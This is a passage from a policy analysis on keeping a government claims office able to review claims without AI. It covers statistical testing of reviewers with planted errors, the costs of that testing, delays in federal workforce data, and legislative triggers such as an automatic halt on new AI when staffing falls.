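The first two reviewers are equally good at telling bad files from good ones, and the second catches more errors only by flagging more files of both kinds.

The last 60 percent row shows a flaw in the model clause, which requires each reviewer to find at least 60 percent of the errors in a test but sets no limit on false alarms. A reviewer could pass by flagging six files in ten without reading them. The clause should require a d′ of at least 1.9, which corresponds to catching 60 percent of errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The agency should still report both rates, because a reviewer who rarely flags files could reach 1.9 while catching only a third of the errors.

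On the scale used earlier to set the detection floor, total evidence is d′ squared. A d′ of 1.645 therefore gives 2.71, the sum of the 0.25 baseline and the skill level of 2.46 needed to catch half of all errors.

### What the scores can and cannot separate

With 100 planted errors and 100 clean files, a d′ of 1.645 has a standard error of about 0.25. The true value could easily be two standard errors higher or lower, so at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the reviewers might catch anywhere from 31 to 69 percent of errors.

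Most of this uncertainty comes from the clean files. Reviewers with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will wrongly flag only about five in 100, but by chance they might flag three, which gives a score of 1.88, or eight, which gives 1.41. With 400 clean files, the standard error falls to about 0.16 and the range narrows to between 37 and 63 percent. Using 400 planted errors and 100 clean files instead would reduce the standard error only to 0.22, and planted errors take more work to prepare.

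Even the smaller test can distinguish a team that catches half of all errors from one that catches 90 percent, because their scores differ by about five standard errors. But it can't detect gradual decline. If reviewers lose 15 percent of their skill in a period, as in the earlier simulation, detection falls from 50 to about 45 percent. The office would need roughly 7,000 files of each kind in both tests to have an 80 percent chance of telling that change apart from luck. Four such periods would lower detection to about 34 percent, and even with 400 clean files in each test, the difference would be suggestive but not conclusive. An office therefore has to look at the trend over several years rather than treat one slightly lower score as proof of decline.

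The same files can reveal whether reviewers defer to the tool. Suppose the tool alone catches 80 percent of errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a d′ of 2.5. If the reviewers and the tool bring independent evidence, the squares of their scores add up:

1.645² + 2.5² = 8.96, which gives a combined d′ of 2.99.

Together, the reviewers and the tool should catch 91 percent of errors. If they catch only 83 percent, the reviewers add little to what the tool finds alone. The reviewers may be deferring to the tool or relying on the same evidence as it does. Part of the gap could also arise because the tool gives a yes or no instead of a graded score. The office needs results from the whole team to measure a gap of this size with any confidence.

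Testing the tool on newly settled cases each year is useful in itself, because a falling score may mean its accuracy has slipped while the service appeared to run normally.

Test scores can't show how reviewers would handle an error that nobody thought to plant. If the tool fails because claims have changed, reviewers will face unfamiliar cases too, so the test should include some. A manager may still ignore reviewers who catch every planted error, so the office should also track what happened to the real errors that reviewers reported.

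### What testing costs and how people get around it

The cheapest sound test for the example office uses 100 planted errors and 400 live claims that its reviewers have to decide anyway. The reviewers spend extra time on the 100 planted cases. Other experienced staff prepare those cases and recheck the 400 live claims. If each of these tasks takes as long as an ordinary unaided decision, the yearly cost is

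(100 + 100 + 400) ÷ 600 = 1 post,

or $200,000. That adds a quarter to the $800,000 cost of the model clause. The office gets something back, since about 20 of the 400 live claims will contain a real error that it can correct. States that run the same federal benefit could also share the cost of preparing cases.

This test measures the team as a whole. With ten reviewers, each would see only about ten planted errors, too few to score them individually. Giving each reviewer 100 errors and 100 clean files would add 2,000 decisions, more than three full-time posts' worth of work. A small test for each person takes little time but is unreliable: on 20 planted errors, a reviewer who normally catches half would score at least 60 percent about one time in four. The clause would therefore work better if it applied the required score to the whole team and kept individual tests for people who had fallen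 behind on practice. US reactor operators each take an operating test every year, but a mistake in a control room can do far more harm than one in a claims office.

The people who run the track will want a good score, and they can inflate it by planting obvious errors, reusing last year's files, warning the team, or sending the difficult cases to the best two reviewers. An outside body should therefore choose the errors, preferably from mistakes found through appeals and audits, and assign them at random. Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted cases but not which ones. Because people who expect a test may read more carefully than usual, the score is probably still slightly too high.

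### Figures that arrive after the people have left

The US government now publishes staffing figures much faster than before. OPM launched a new workforce data website in January 2026 and added a tool for building custom tables in May, according to GAO. OPM's *Getting Started* guide says the site will be updated monthly, whereas data on the previous site could be six or more months late. By September 2026, the new site showed a net loss of 258,108 employees since January 20, 2025, although some Defense Department data were missing (OPM's *Workforce Changes*).

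Government-wide staffing totals hid the losses among review staff. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) analyzed the monthly files through August. Across the government, departures had returned to roughly their usual rate and hiring was recovering. But about 2,600 claims examiners had left the Department of Veterans Affairs since January 2025, and the department had hired 19. The tax service was hiring tax examiners again, but 821 of the 822 new ones were temporary or on fixed terms. Of the 118 largest combinations of agency and occupation, 65 had shrunk by at least a tenth since January 2025.

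Monthly data let an outsider find these losses within weeks, but they don't oblige anyone to respond. Veterans Affairs hired only six claims examiners in the first eight months of 2026, while the figures were public, though it may have judged that it needed no more. The data also don't show how many of the remaining examiners could decide a claim without AI, because occupation codes don't record that ability.

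Cuts can also disrupt the supply of data. Rozen reported in *Musk Team Gutted Unit That Tracks Federal Staff Hiring, Firing* that the unit behind the old figures was among those cut in the efficiency drive. In December 2026 OPM closed public access to two dashboards, calling this a precaution while it reviewed the data and how much of it people could access (Heckman, 2026, *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information*). A law on unaided review should require the agency to send its form directly to the legislature, so that the figures don't depend on a website.

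Inspectors general report every six months. The Partnership for Public Service found that their reports for the second half of fiscal year 2025 took an average of 106 days to reach the public, compared with the usual 53. The 43-day government shutdown probably explains much of the difference, and the average delay later returned to normal. Even 106 days was within the legal limit of about 120. An inspector general has about a month to finish the report, the head of the agency has 30 days to send it to Congress, and the agency then has 60 days to publish it.

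The report from Homeland Security's inspector general took nine months, roughly five months longer than the law allows. That office went through three funding lapses in the fiscal year. A team of fourteen reviewers that loses 10 percent of its members each quarter would shrink to about ten in nine months, so a report that took that long would give legislators an outdated account of the team. A one-page form with a 30-day deadline would avoid most of this delay.

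Reporting is most likely to change a decision when the figures reach someone who can act on them before the decision is made. When Congress raised the threshold for grant audits in 1996, it had GAO's estimate of how much money the remaining audits would cover. Figures that arrive after experienced staff have left can still help an agency rebuild, but by then it has to pay for recruitment and training.

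### Four triggers

A legislature can attach a consequence to the form instead of relying on somebody to notice a problem. Suppose five people on a team of twelve resign over a year and nobody replaces them, leaving seven. The table shows what each of four triggers would do.

| Trigger | Result |
|---|---|
| Notice to the legislature before a cut | None, because nobody decided to make a cut |
| Impact assessment before a cut | None, for the same reason |
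| Yearly certificate from an outside auditor | The auditor refuses it, perhaps a year after the first resignation |
| Automatic halt to new AI if the team falls below eight | The halt begins on the day the fifth person leaves |

Prior notice takes little effort and helps against a planned closure because it gives legislators time to object. To also cover resignations, the law would have to require notice whenever the number of filled posts falls below a set level.

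The Defense Department's experience shows that an impact assessment can achieve little if nobody checks it. Since 2021 the law has required the defense secretary to analyze the effects on seven things, including workload, readiness and cost, before reducing planned civilian staffing. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) examined 14 parts of the department that had planned cuts for fiscal years 2023 to 2025. Eleven said they had done some analysis, and three said the law didn't apply to their cuts. Only the Missile Defense Agency could produce documents on all seven effects, and its evidence on readiness was a memo about a workforce review that required officials to identify a 20 percent reduction. The secretary's office had no way to see whether anyone was doing the analysis.

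The 2025 cuts then came too quickly for careful assessment. The department lost 9.9 percent of its civilian staff in a year. Its guidance on the government-wide resignation offer didn't mention the law. When the department later made its own offer, the secretary said exemptions should be rare. The agency that audits defense contracts had won an exemption for its auditors under the government-wide offer. It didn't request one under the department's offer because auditors made up so much of its staff that the exemption wouldn't have been rare.

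In May 2026, GAO found that the department had no plan to assess what it could learn from these changes, and the department agreed to make one. Officials in eight of the 12 parts of the department that GAO studied for 2025 reported measurable benefits, so an assessment might have supported some of the cuts. Congress has since extended the duty to cuts of 50 or more employees outside the normal budget process. Cutting an entire review team of 12 would fall far below that threshold, so a law on unaided review needs a much lower one.

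An outside auditor can judge the quality of the evidence only if the agency hands it over. In September 2026, GAO reported that it couldn't establish the full extent of the Department of Government Efficiency's access to systems at six agencies, or whether staff had followed security rules. Agencies had withheld records, and two disputed GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). A legislature can address this problem by making the certificate expire every year. An agency that withheld its records would then lose the certificate without the auditor having to prove that anything was wrong.

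The automatic halt is the strongest of the four because it doesn't depend on a decision to cut or on an official's willingness to act. The model clause already applies one to the number of reviewers. Extending it to test scores is riskier because a good team can score badly by chance. Suppose the halt applies when a team's score falls below 1.645, equivalent to catching half of all errors. A team that really catches 60 percent would fail about 15 percent of the time on a test with 100 planted errors and 100 clean files. With 400 clean files instead, it would fail about 6 percent of the time.

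The legislature can deal with this by requiring a second test, with new files, before the halt takes effect. The 60 percent team would fail both of the larger tests only about once in 250 times, while a team that catches 35 percent would fail both about 98 percent of the time. The second test costs another $200,000, but it is needed only after a failure, and it would take less than a quarter if the office moved staff to it. During that time the agency should be free to keep using its existing AI, since switching it off would leave the whole caseload to the reviewers who had just failed.
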